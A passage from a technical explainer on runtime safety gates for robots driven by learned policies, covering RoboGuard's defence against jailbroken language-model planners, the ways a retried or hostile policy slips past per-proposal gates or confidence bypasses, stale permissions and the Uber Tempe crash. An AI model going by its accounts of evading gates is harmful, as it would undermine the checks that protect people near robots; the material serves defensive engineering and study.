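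*φ*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ = *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₙ

The program converts the specification into a finite-state machine and runs the proposed plan through it one action at a time. If the plan is `goto(aisle_3)`, `goto(bay_C)`, `lift(pallet_14)`, the first action puts the machine into a violation state that no later action can undo, so the program rejects the plan and substitutes one that complies. A plan that ends in an accepting state passes unchanged.

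Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the specification, whatever the planner proposed. They do not prove that the specification is right. If the model overlooks the person on the ladder, the program will approve a dangerous plan because it satisfies the specification.

The researchers tested RoboGuard using GPT-4o for both the planner and the shielded model. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and simulated each version in three environments, for 210 trials per attack method. Without RoboGuard, the planner carried out 1.3% of the requests when they were stated plainly and 92.3% when software reworded them to get round its training. RoboGuard reduced the 92.3% to 2.3%. In the hardest test, where the attacking software also had access to RoboGuard's internal state, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. RoboGuard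 still allowed all ten harmless tasks to go ahead.

On a real four-wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, all 35 reworded harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. Even if the 35 trials were independent, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because the 35 requests were variations on only seven.

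The remaining failures in simulation came from the specifications, as the proof implies. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of the attacks in the simulated office rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard can also respond to changes during a task. In one trial on the real robot, the planner was told to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the mapping software detected someone, the model wrote a new constraint and the program blocked the approach. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* simulated a reimplementation of RoboGuard that detected nothing after execution began, so that simulation may understate what the original can do. However, RoboGuard checks only plans, so it would not detect a grip that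 was too tight. It also depends on the mapping software to detect people in time.

### Giving the safety filter a semantic limit

Some hazards depend on how the robot carries out an action. Kim and colleagues give the example of not pouring coffee too fast, a requirement that a list of commands such as `pour(coffee)` cannot express. They also point out that a physical safety filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and that a model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. In a *semantic safety filter*, a model identifies the hazard and a fast controller enforces the resulting limit.

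For the aerosol cans, the model would examine the load and the surroundings once and return a limit, such as staying 2 m from the heater. The reflex layer would then increase the heater's margin in its barrier function from the 0.5 m used for ordinary obstacles to 2 m. The filter can enforce this margin in every control period without running the model again.

In a 2025 system by Brunke and colleagues, a language model generates contextual constraints for a robot arm. Ravichandran and colleagues object that the system provides no way to edit those constraints while the robot is working. This would matter in the warehouse, where the 2 m limit should end when the robot has put down the cans.

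To prevent spills, for which a distance is not much use, some researchers use a *learned world model*, a network trained to predict how a scene will change after each action. The model represents each scene as a latent. People label recordings of spills, and another network learns which latents correspond to a spill. Backward reachability analysis, using the model's predictions in place of equations of motion, then estimates the latents from which the robot can no longer avoid a spill. The filter overrides any command that would lead to one of those latents.

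The substitution weakens the guarantee. An engineer can check a stopping-distance calculation by measuring the brakes and verifying the formula, but here the boundary of the safe set is the output of a network trained on some spills and not others. Kim and colleagues warn that such methods degrade considerably in unfamiliar conditions and cannot guarantee physical safety during execution. It therefore makes sense to let a learned limit tighten the engineer's limits but never relax them. An error in the learned limit could then fail to prevent a spill or stop the robot needlessly, but it could not permit a collision that the original filter would have prevented.

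### Whether a learned judge can authorise anything

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues conclude that learned judgement can inform the decision layer but cannot be the only basis for authorisation. They argue that an operator needs to know which rule is in force, and that a model's good behaviour does not establish this.

The researchers tested whether teaching a model the rule would be enough. They trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters to refuse certain actions, then tested them on new cases from a set of 14 scenarios. For comparison, they also trained the models on a scrambled rule with no usable content. Training on the real rule worked little or no better than training on the scrambled one. The models became more cautious in general but did not learn what the operator wanted them to refuse.

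The taught rule made no difference for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because both already made reasonable choices without it. Qin and colleagues object that those choices come from the models' own tendencies, which the operator did not write and cannot audit. The two models also gave identical answers to a separate 24-question test, so an operator using that test could not tell whether a supplier had replaced one with the other.

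The result for the larger models is less conclusive than it appears. If a model already answers every scenario sensibly, the test cannot show whether it would follow a rule that common sense does not suggest. The hold on pallet 14 is such a rule, because nothing about the pallet looks wrong. A better test would use arbitrary restrictions like this one. Whatever the result, the operator would still need a rule that applies after the model is replaced.

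A more serious objection is that writing the rule down does not remove the learned judgement. Someone still has to write "put nothing flammable on a hot surface", and some component has to recognise the toy and the stove. Qin and colleagues accept that the specification problem "does not disappear", but argue that a written boundary at least makes it explicit and open to inspection. In a kitchen, though, the effect verifier their guarantee requires would probably include a vision model, so applying the written rule would still depend on what a trained network detects.

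The conclusion is more convincing for facts the site already records. The decision layer can look up who made a request, whether a pallet is on hold and whether the cold store is closed without consulting any model. If the learned judge can only refuse an action or add a limit, nobody can release pallet 14 by misleading it. But this restriction does not help the judge notice the aerosol cans. If it misses them, the robot will put them beside the heater, and the staff may have stopped checking for such hazards because they trust the judge.

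Operators can reduce how many facts a model has to supply. The warehouse's stock record can list a hazard class for every pallet, and its site map can show the heater. A simple program can then enforce the 2 m limit without recognising anything in an image. A temperature sensor can detect whether a stove is hot. But few homes keep records of items such as soft toys, so a household robot would have to rely on the learned judge much more often.

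## When safety does not depend on the learned policy

An operator who retrains or replaces the learned policy can keep the safety argument if it relies only on the gate, the fallback and the robot's hardware. If it relies on tests of the old policy, someone has to repeat them on the new one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, sets out the conditions for keeping the argument, and its central proof is short enough to work through by hand.

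### Retrying until the gate makes a mistake

Many gates test each proposal separately, for example by having a trained network score it or by simulating what would happen next. Suppose such a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. Someone is kneeling behind the parked trolley, so every route past it is unsafe, and the gate refuses the policy's first proposal. A flow-matching policy starts from fresh noise each time, so the software can simply request another proposal, and then another. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one of *k* unsafe proposals is

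1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*

where *α* is the error rate for a single proposal. With *α* = 0.05, the result is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. Nobody has to attack the robot for this to happen, because ordinary retrying is enough.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the gate makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the probability stays at 0.05 however many proposals the policy makes. In the worst case, no two errors coincide and the probability is *kα*, which reaches 0.5 for 10 proposals and 1 for 20. Designers rarely know which case applies to their gate, so they can infer little about the robot's error rate from the gate's error rate per proposal.

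Limiting retries would help somewhat. With at most ten attempts and an error rate of 0.5% per proposal, the total chance of an error could not exceed 5%. But selection can also happen during training. If engineers fine-tune the policy on logs of admitted proposals, it will learn to produce whatever the gate tends to admit, including proposals admitted by mistake.

### Certifying the actions first

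The preprint solves this by having the gate work out which actions are acceptable before it considers any proposal. An action is *viable* if it keeps the robot within its physical limits and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. In every control period, the gate computes a *certified set* of actions. The robot executes the policy's proposal if it is in the set; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The number of proposals the policy makes does not affect the set. The gate can therefore fail in only one way per period, by certifying a set that contains a nonviable action. A gate that avoids this is *setwise sound*.

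The robot does not know its exact state, so the gate has to allow for every state that the sensor readings leave possible. If *C* is the range of possible states, the gate can certify

*A*(*C*) = the actions that are viable in every state in *C*

Suppose the warehouse robot will be between 0.9 and 1.1 m from the trolley at the end of the next control period. It has the same brakes as before, with a delay of 0.25 s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², and must stay 0.5 m away. At 1.1 m, it could stop in time from speeds up to 1.04 m/s. At 0.9 m, the limit is 0.8 m/s, since it would travel 0.2 m during the delay and 0.2 m while braking. The gate therefore certifies speeds from 0 to 0.8 m/s. If a better sensor narrowed the range to between 0.98 and 1.02 m, the gate could raise the limit to 0.9 m/s and still keep the robot 0.5 m away.

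A safety filter based on a control barrier function solves a quadratic program whose constraint defines a set of admissible commands, whatever the policy proposes. That set is correct only if the filter has an accurate model and knows the exact state.

### The separation theorem

The first part of the theorem concerns a single control period. Over all possible policies,

the highest probability of executing a nonviable proposal = the probability that the certified set contains a nonviable action

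The proof has two steps. First, the robot executes only proposals in the certified set, so it can execute a nonviable one only if the set contains one. The probability on the left therefore cannot exceed the one on the right, whatever the policy. Second, a hostile policy that knows the robot's true state and can see the certified set reaches this bound, because it proposes a nonviable action whenever the set contains one.

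The theorem allows the policy to use the true state and all the sensor noise so far, and to coordinate its proposals over time. No real policy has this much information. Because the theorem holds even for such a policy, it also covers retraining, retries, unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks.

The second part covers a whole period of operation, such as a shift, and needs two more conditions. The policy must have no other route to the motors. Before the robot runs, engineers must also have shown that it stays within its limits as long as every executed proposal is viable and the fallback takes over only while the earlier certified sets have been sound. The probability of a violation during that period then has an upper bound that does not depend on the policy, so the operator could replace the policy partway through without changing the bound.

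A gate must be setwise sound to limit the probability of executing a nonviable proposal for every policy, so the gate that tests proposals one at a time cannot guarantee such a limit. Setwise soundness is not strictly necessary for avoiding harm, however, because a nonviable action is one without a safety certificate, and the robot may execute it without hitting the trolley.

### Adding up the risk over a shift

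The limit on the probability of a violation is

*Γ* + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*

*Γ* (gamma) is the probability that, at some point during the shift, the robot's true state lies outside the range the gate is using. *ε*ₜ (epsilon) is the probability that, in control period *t*, the gate's calculation certifies an action that is not viable throughout that range. Σ means the sum over all control periods. *η* (eta) is the probability that the engineers' design argument fails, for example because the brakes are weaker than they assumed.

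The warehouse robot makes 20 decisions a second, or 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose *Γ* is 0.0001 and *η* is 0.00005. The table shows how the limit depends on *ε*.

| Error probability per decision | Sum over the shift | Limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.576 | 0.57615 |
| One in a billion | 0.000576 | 0.000726 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.00015 |

An error rate of one in a million still leaves a limit of more than one half. The preprint therefore recommends a deterministic calculation that can certify only actions that are viable throughout the range. The stopping-distance calculation is one example. With such a calculation, all the *ε* terms are zero and the limit becomes *Γ* + *η*. The engineers have to prove that the calculation is correct when they build it, because determinism alone is not enough. A trained network with fixed weights is also deterministic,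 but it may certify the same bad action every time.

The remaining 0.00015 corresponds to an average of at most one violation in about 6,700 shifts, which a fleet of 20 robots, each working three shifts a day, would complete in about 111 days. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower, but an operator should decide whether the limit is acceptable before relying on it.

*Γ* is easy to underestimate. If the state consists of 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%, assuming independent errors. The probability also has to cover the entire shift. If the range misses the true state with probability one in a million in each period, adding these probabilities over the shift gives 0.576 again.

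The least obvious requirement is that *Γ* and *η* must hold for every policy. If engineers estimate the sensor error from recordings of the old policy, the estimate may be too low for a new policy that takes a different route, past pallets in reflective shrink-wrap, where the distance sensor is less accurate. The preprint makes this objection to methods that calibrate the range on the runs of one controller. A range based on a hard limit on sensor error avoids the problem if the limit is correct. *η* has a similar weakness, since a policy that brakes hard ten times as often could overheat brakes that the old policy never strained. Engineers are justified in replacing the network without new safety tests only if they have already allowed for such behaviour. How small *Γ* can be also depends on whether the sensors can distinguish safe states from dangerous ones.

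### Waivers and bypasses

A gate may use information from the policy if that information can only make it stricter. For example, the policy could suggest a list of actions and the gate could certify only the viable ones. A shortcut that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence makes the gate less strict, and a hostile policy would bypass the gate by always reporting maximum confidence. An ordinary policy could bypass it by accident. The five networks that agreed on about 1.2 m/s at the blind corner would report very high confidence there, so the gate would skip the check where someone might be about to step out.

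A direct route to the motors has a similar effect. If the policy can use it with probability *p*, nonviable commands reach the motors at a rate of at least *p* times the rate at which the policy proposes them. Suppose a fault in a diagnostic program lets one command in 1,000 through unchecked, and 2% of the policy's commands are nonviable. On average, 11 or 12 nonviable commands would reach the motors each shift. The robot's safety would again depend on the policy, because the next version might propose nonviable commands 20% of the time and the gate would not limit the consequences.

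### Adding the decision layer

The theorem covers one gate on the path to the motors. According to the preprint, several gates on separate channels would require redoing the risk calculation. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot with a reflex layer and a decision layer unless the two act as a single gate.

They can do so if the decision layer supplies a set of permitted actions and the robot executes a proposal only if it is in both that set and the certified set. The overlap of the two sets contains only certified actions, so if the certified set contains no nonviable action, neither does the overlap, and the limit of 0.00015 on physical violations still applies. This conclusion is an inference from the theorem, which does not mention permission, and it requires the fallback to be permitted at all times.

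The permitted set can also be wrong, for example if an inspector puts the hold on the wrong pallet. If that happened in one shift in 1,000, the probability of either a physical violation or an unauthorised action would be at most 0.00015 + 0.001, or 0.00115. In this example, improving the records would help far more than improving the brakes.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026, preprint) proves a version of the two-gate result without probabilities. For a robot in state *s* at time *t*, it defines the set of actions the mission authorises and a safety test that returns 1 if an action is safe in that state and 0 otherwise. The controller executes an action only if both gates accept it. The proof takes the actions in order. The first is authorised and safe because it passed both gates, and so is each later action in the state that the earlier ones produced. The whole sequence is therefore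 authorised and safe, even if an attacker fully controls the planner.

The result assumes that both gates are correct according to their own rules and models. It also assumes that they only accept or refuse commands, so it does not cover a reflex layer that changes them. It does not guarantee that there will be an action that satisfies both gates.

Each gate must also be able to veto an action on its own. If a designer instead had each gate score actions from 0 to 1, averaged the two scores and admitted anything that reached 0.5, a perfectly safe but forbidden action would score 0.5 and go ahead. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), a single-author preprint on software agents, shows that a weighted sum avoids this only when the threshold is higher than the largest total the other gates can reach without the one that refuses.

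### When no action is both permitted and safe

The stock-taker has signed in to aisle 3, so the robot may drive there at no more than 0.6 m/s. A forklift enters the aisle and heads towards the robot at 1.0 m/s. It is 2 m away and will turn off into bay C after 5 seconds. The aisle behind the robot is clear for 10 m, so the robot can reverse.

If the robot reverses at speed *v*, the gap after 5 seconds is

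2 − 5 × (1.0 − *v*) = 5*v* − 3

To keep 0.5 m away from the forklift, the robot has to reverse at 0.7 m/s or more. Its maximum speed is 1.2 m/s, so the physically safe speeds run from 0.7 to 1.2 m/s. The permitted speeds run from 0 to 0.6 m/s, so no speed is both physically safe and permitted. The robot's usual fallback of standing still is permitted but leads to a collision.

Two barrier functions can conflict in the same way. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) describes a case in which a command can satisfy either function's condition but not both. The robot could then stay in either safe set alone, but it is not guaranteed to stay in their overlap.

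The forklift example shows how to avoid this. If the robot starts reversing when the forklift is 2.5 m away, a speed of 0.6 m/s leaves exactly 0.5 m after 5 seconds. The speed limit has made a 2 m gap unsafe, so the reflex layer should have acted earlier. Either engineers have to compute the safe set using only the commands the robot has permission to use, or the site has to write an exception into the permission so that the robot may drive faster to avoid a vehicle. The solution has to be in place before the robot enters the aisle.

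Engineers can check barrier functions for conflicts in advance. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) calls a group of these functions compatible if every state in a region containing the safe set has at least one admissible command. Its algorithm needs to run only once, before the robot starts work. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves compatibility, under certain conditions, for upper and lower limits on several quantities at once. The filter's optimisation problem then always has exactly one solution.

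A check made in advance covers only the limits the engineers included. In the warehouse, the 0.6 m/s limit takes effect whenever someone signs in on foot. Before it issues a permission, the decision layer therefore needs to look up whether the robot can still avoid a forklift within the new limits. If the robot cannot, the decision layer should send it another way.

### Altering an authorised command

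A reflex layer that changes commands can also turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. Suppose again that the warehouse robot can slide sideways. It has permission to drive along aisle 3, and the closed cold store begins 0.1 m to its right. The policy proposes 0.6 m/s straight ahead. A trolley stands diagonally ahead on the left, so moving right opens the gap as fast as moving forward closes it. At this distance, the barrier condition is

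forward speed − rightward speed ≤ 0.2 m/s

The proposed command gives 0.6, so the filter selects the nearest command that satisfies the condition, which is 0.4 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the right. This would take the robot into the cold store after half a second. Slowing to 0.2 m/s without turning would also satisfy the condition, but it is farther from the proposed command. The decision layer approved driving along the aisle and the reflex layer correctly avoided the trolley, but the robot would still enter an area where it had no permission to go.

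Kim and colleagues' design could have this problem. A decision gate screens the plan first, and an action gate then constrains or modifies the commands. Unless something compares the modified command with the permission, the approval applies to an action the robot never carries out.

Besanson studies the same problem in a simulated shop where software places orders. One gate replaces a faulty unit cost with a trusted one, which changes the value of the order. In one case, the value rose from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54, but a system that had checked everything once, using the original figures, let the order through. In a scenario built to provoke this error, a single round of checks admitted 239 such orders out of 10,164 decisions. When every gate checked the final version again, none got through. These figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice,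 and the study did not involve a robot, but the mechanism is the same as in the aisle.

### The order of checks

Besanson proves that the order of the checks does not affect the verdict if no gate alters the action, because an action must pass every gate to be approved.

Rules about sequences of actions need more care because the order in which monitors apply them can matter. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) study monitors that never change an action but can hold back the end of a sequence. Suppose one monitor requires every plan to end with the fork lowered, another allows at most three steps, and the plan is to lift, lower, lift and lower. If the fork monitor goes first, it passes all four steps. The other monitor then cuts the plan to three, and the robot finishes with its fork raised. If the step limit goes first, it cuts the plan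 to lift, lower and lift. The fork monitor then holds back the last lift, so the robot obeys both rules. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that the robot obeys both rules whenever the first monitor enforces a rule whose violation no later step can repair, such as a limit on the number of steps.

If a gate alters an action, any earlier approval is out of date, because the change may satisfy that gate's rule but break another. Every gate must therefore check the final version, and no gate may alter it afterwards.

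If two gates can alter the action, their order also matters. Suppose the policy proposes 1.2 m/s straight ahead, the decision layer limits the overall speed to 0.6 m/s, and the trolley is in the same place. Applying the speed limit first and the barrier filter second gives 0.4 m/s forward and 0.2 m/s to the right. Applying the filter first and then scaling down the result gives about 0.49 m/s forward and 0.35 m/s to the right. Both commands respect the speed limit and avoid the trolley, but the second sends the robot sideways much faster. Besanson found that the order of two alterations changed the result in 86 of 243 test cases in the shop simulation. He recommends specifying the order in the site's rules instead of leaving it to whoever programs the system.

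For the warehouse robot, this leads to the following order:

1. Before the job starts, the decision layer issues a permission with limits on region, speed, load and time.
2. In each control period, the learned policy proposes a command.
3. The reflex layer finds the nearest command that satisfies both the physical limits and the limits in the permission.
4. A final check compares that command with both sets of limits. It can accept or refuse the command but cannot change it.
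5. If step 3 finds no command, or step 4 refuses it, the fallback takes over and the reflex layer informs the decision layer.

In the cold-store example, step 3 would include the doorway as a limit on rightward speed, and the filter would slow the robot to 0.2 m/s instead of turning it. As Or notes, a filter can do this only if the permission is in a form it can evaluate, such as a line on the map. Step 4 catches wrong results from the optimiser, using a simple comparison that engineers can verify separately. Neither step needs input from a person or a language model, so both can run 20 times a second.

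Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of servers, has used this order for years. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, components that can modify a request all run before those that only accept or reject it. The later components therefore receive the final version of the request (Kubernetes, 2019).

Besanson's proof that rechecking works assumes that nothing changes between the final check and the action. A moving robot can satisfy this only approximately, because the permission may expire or someone may step into the aisle in those few milliseconds. The rule that nothing may alter the command after the final check is also easy to break by accident. On a humanoid like Figure's, for example, the final check has to come after the learned balance controller, because that controller can change the command.

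Step 5 raises the question of whether the original permission still applies after the fallback. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one answer, used in a remotely controlled robot arm. If the operator keeps pushing the arm towards an object when it is already at the boundary, the software takes over, returns the arm to its starting pose and discards the operator's last target. The arm then stays paused until the operator authorises it again. This takes time, but an operator who has pushed against a limit for several seconds may have misunderstood the situation. A warehouse could require reauthorisation only after repeated interventions, so that the robot does not need a supervisor's approval every time a parked trolley triggers one.

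### What each layer promises the others

In the aisle with the forklift, both layers worked as designed and still left the robot without an acceptable action. Engineers can find such gaps before the robot runs by using *contract-based design*. Each component has a contract that states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. Engineers then check that another component's guarantee or separate evidence, such as a brake test, covers each assumption.

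| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Nothing that safety depends on | Nothing that safety depends on |
| Reflex layer | Load up to 800 kg; deceleration of at least 1.6 m/s²; delay of at most 0.25 s; distance error of at most 0.1 m | Every command satisfies the physical limits and the permission, or the fallback takes over; it reports every intervention |
| Decision layer | Correct identities and records; reports of every intervention | Limits in quantities the robot can measure; at least one safe command within them; no job that breaks the reflex layer's assumptions |

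The first row allows the operator to replace the network. If the reflex layer relied on the policy never accelerating near a person, for example, that assumption would need new evidence after every update.

The 900 kg pallet shows why the last guarantee in the table matters. Even if the supervisor approves the lift and the fork can carry the pallet, the reflex layer's braking figure applies only up to 800 kg. With a heavier load, the robot could brake too late and stop inside the margin, as in the Simplex example. The decision layer can prevent this by refusing the load or by including its weight in the permission, so that the reflex layer can use the lower deceleration.

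Zheng and colleagues list what such an interface has to define besides the data format, including units, coordinate systems, how long a value remains valid, how uncertain it is and where it came from. A component should also be able to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. If the distance sensor fails, for instance, the reflex layer needs to receive "unknown" instead of the last good reading. Zheng and colleagues caution that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself. Someone has to verify it and update it as the model, its data and its surroundings change.

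The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds response deadlines and computing resources to what a safety filter's interface must specify. It also describes a time limit on each action chunk, after which the system withholds the remaining actions unless it has checked them again. An operator installing a new policy can easily overlook these items. The new network may send speeds in the same format and reach the motors only through the gate, yet need twice as much computing time. If it shares a processor with the reflex layer, the gate may miss its deadline even though nobody has changed the gate's code.

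## Timing, conflicting commands and safe stopping

Every layer works from slightly outdated information, and the robot keeps moving while the layer computes. The delays range from under a millisecond to more than ten seconds. A gate that misses its deadline is an extreme case of this problem.

### How far the robot travels during a decision

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how slow decisions affect language-model agents that had to rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and high winds. Many simulators pause while a model computes its answer, but this one kept running, so a fire continued to spread while the model was deciding. In the fire scenes, GPT-5 rescued 73% of the objects' value when the simulation paused and 35% when it kept running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77% to 10%. A simple rule-based agent that decides almost instantly scored 33%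 and 35% respectively. The agents stood still while they waited, so these losses come only from lost time, whereas a robot that keeps moving while it waits can also hit something.

The table puts their measurements beside those of systems described earlier, with the distance the warehouse robot would cover in the same time.

| Component | Time per update or decision | Distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
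| Learned policy: π0.7, between chunks | 0.3 or 0.5 s | 0.36 or 0.6 m |
| Learned policy: CLIFT, between chunks | 1.6 s | 1.9 m |
| Learned balance: Figure's System 0 | 0.001 s | 1.2 mm |
| Reflex layer: Jäger's delivery robot, Agarwal's filter | 0.05 s | 6 cm |
| Decision layer: rule check, as Qin and colleagues estimate it | up to about 0.0005 s | 0.6 mm |
| Decision layer: He and Yu's panels of language models | 1.45 to 4.12 s | 1.7 to 4.9 m |
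| One language model choosing an action, in Zheng and Mao's tests | 2.5 to 14.4 s | 3.0 to 17 m |

The decision layer can be the fastest part of the robot or the slowest, depending on whether it looks up a rule or queries a language model. At normal speed, the robot travels 2.4 m during a two-second decision. It normally needs 1.25 m of clear floor to stop with its margin intact, but it would need 3.65 m if it had to wait for that decision before braking. To wait and still need only 1.25 m, it would have to drive at 0.32 m/s, about a quarter of its normal speed.

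The slow judgement therefore has to be made before the robot moves, as with the 2 m limit for the aerosol cans. Similarly, the best agent in the rescue tests acted at once on a stored plan while a language model reviewed the plan in the background. It saved 44% of the value on average, compared with 25% for the best agent that waited for a language model each time. But a decision made in advance can be wrong by the time the robot acts on it.

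### How a permission goes stale

In computer security, this is called the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem: a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. One of its defences rewrites a request such as "check whether the user has permission, then delete the folder" to tell the agent to delete the folder only if the user has permission at that moment. This helps only if the tool that deletes the folder also checks the permission.

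Suppose the decision layer issues the permission for pallet 14 at 14:06:10, valid until 14:15. An inspector puts the pallet back on hold at 14:07, but when the robot slides its fork underneath at 14:07:30, everything in the permission still looks correct.

An expiry time limits how long such an error can last, but here that is still almost nine minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a preprint, points out that a permission can also remain valid after its task is finished. If the robot delivers the pallet at 14:10, it could fetch it again in the remaining five minutes, unless the permission also limits the number of uses. With a two-second expiry that a program keeps renewing, the new hold would take effect quickly, but the robot would also stop whenever the wireless network dropped out for more than two seconds.

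Limits on region and speed work without a network because the reflex layer can check every command against them. Chepuri and Srivastava check whether the mission is still active, whether the object and locations are on signed lists, and whether each number is within its bounds. A refusal includes a reason, such as "expired" or "object out of scope", which helps the planner find an alternative. These limits prevent the robot from using an old permission in a different aisle, but not from using it on the pallet on hold, which is still where the permission says it should be.

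The robot can detect the hold only by checking the records again. With π0.7's longer interval between chunks, it could check every 0.5 s, or 57,600 times in an eight-hour shift. A program that compares records can easily keep up with that rate, but a language model that needs two seconds per answer cannot. The checks should not go to the supervisor either because, according to the same preprint, people who have to reauthorise too often grow tired and give broad approvals that the system remembers.

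A check that reads only the current status can miss a relevant change. Suppose the inspectors impose the hold at 14:07:00, replace a damaged carton, and lift the hold at 14:07:20. A status check at 14:07:30 finds no hold, but comparing the record's version number shows that something has changed, and the pallet may now have a different weight. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a preprint on factory equipment, describes a method that combines such versions with a time window and a deadline, and checks all of them before releasing the action.

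Another remedy is to number the state of the site's permissions. In the preprint *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), this number is called an epoch, and each permission carries the epoch in force when the system issued it. When someone withdraws authority, the epoch changes and the enforcement point rejects every permission with an old epoch. It also compares a digest, a short code computed from the action's details, so that nobody can reuse an approval for pallet 14 to move pallet 15. An exact match suits a pallet number but not a wheel speed, which changes 20 times a second and needs upper and lower limits instead.

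| Remedy | Longest the robot could act despite the new hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry at 14:15 | 8 minutes | Ignores every change before then |
| Two-second expiry with automatic renewal | 2 s | A short network failure stops the robot |
| Limits on region and speed | Until the job ends | Cannot detect a change in the records |
| Check before every chunk | 0.5 s | Misses a change during the chunk |
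| New epoch on withdrawal | As long as the message takes | Fails if the message is lost |

A warehouse would probably need several of these together. The limits protect the robot's surroundings even when the network is down, the epoch delivers a withdrawal quickly, and a short expiry covers the case where the message never arrives.

A single score combining all the changes would be less suitable for checking whether a permission is still valid. Zheng and Mao's agent discards its stored plan when a weighted sum of elapsed time, its own movement, changes in objects and changes in the hazard passes a threshold. This is a reasonable way to decide when to replan. If a permission were checked this way, however, a hold on one of 500 pallets would barely change the sum, even though that hold alone should stop the lift.

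Even an immediate recheck leaves a small gap before the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a preprint, demonstrates a related failure with a working software agent. The program that carried out an approved change rechecked the user, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permission, but not the version of the file, so it overwrote newer work from another session. This single case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Comparing the file's version would still fail if the other session saved its work between the comparison and the write. The preprint's solution is to combine the comparison and the write into one indivisible step.

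A robot cannot lift a pallet in one indivisible step, but the site can approximate this by locking the records and spaces involved. If the stock system locks pallet 14's record when the robot starts to lift, an inspector who tries to impose a hold will learn that the lift is under way and can order a stop. A gate to aisle 3 could admit either a robot or a person on foot and make the other wait. Each lock delays somebody, so it makes sense to hold it only for the few seconds when a change would be dangerous.

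### Which layer prevails

Each gate has a veto, so the stricter limit applies in most disagreements. If the decision layer allows 1.2 m/s and the reflex layer allows 0.4 m/s, the robot drives at 0.4 m/s.

The rule is less helpful when two components send commands. If both command braking, it seems obvious that the brake controller should apply the harder braking, but engineers have to build that in. They had not done so in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

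### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that both Uber's system and Volvo's own emergency braking could have braked for her, but Volvo's switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no way to choose between braking commands from the two systems.

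Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and detected an emergency only 1.2 s before the impact.

The system then held back its brakes for one second by design, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 s before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

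Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the crash. The speeds in the report imply that the car was about 22 m away when the system recognised the emergency. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it needed 1.4 s to reach that rate because it limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking under these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, or to about 37 km/h with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

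Volvo simulated what its disabled system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably when the British organisation Thatcham Research reproduced the crash on a closed course.

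The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, and concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

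After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, kept Volvo's braking active and agreed with Volvo on when each system has priority. It also removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so that result does not show how often the system would have braked needlessly at its earlier limit of 72 km/h.

Auto GCAS also delays its response to avoid needless interventions, but it still acts in time, whereas Uber's system waited too long and left the rest to a person. If a robot hands control to someone, its fallback should keep running until that person has taken over.

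### Dodging into a forbidden area

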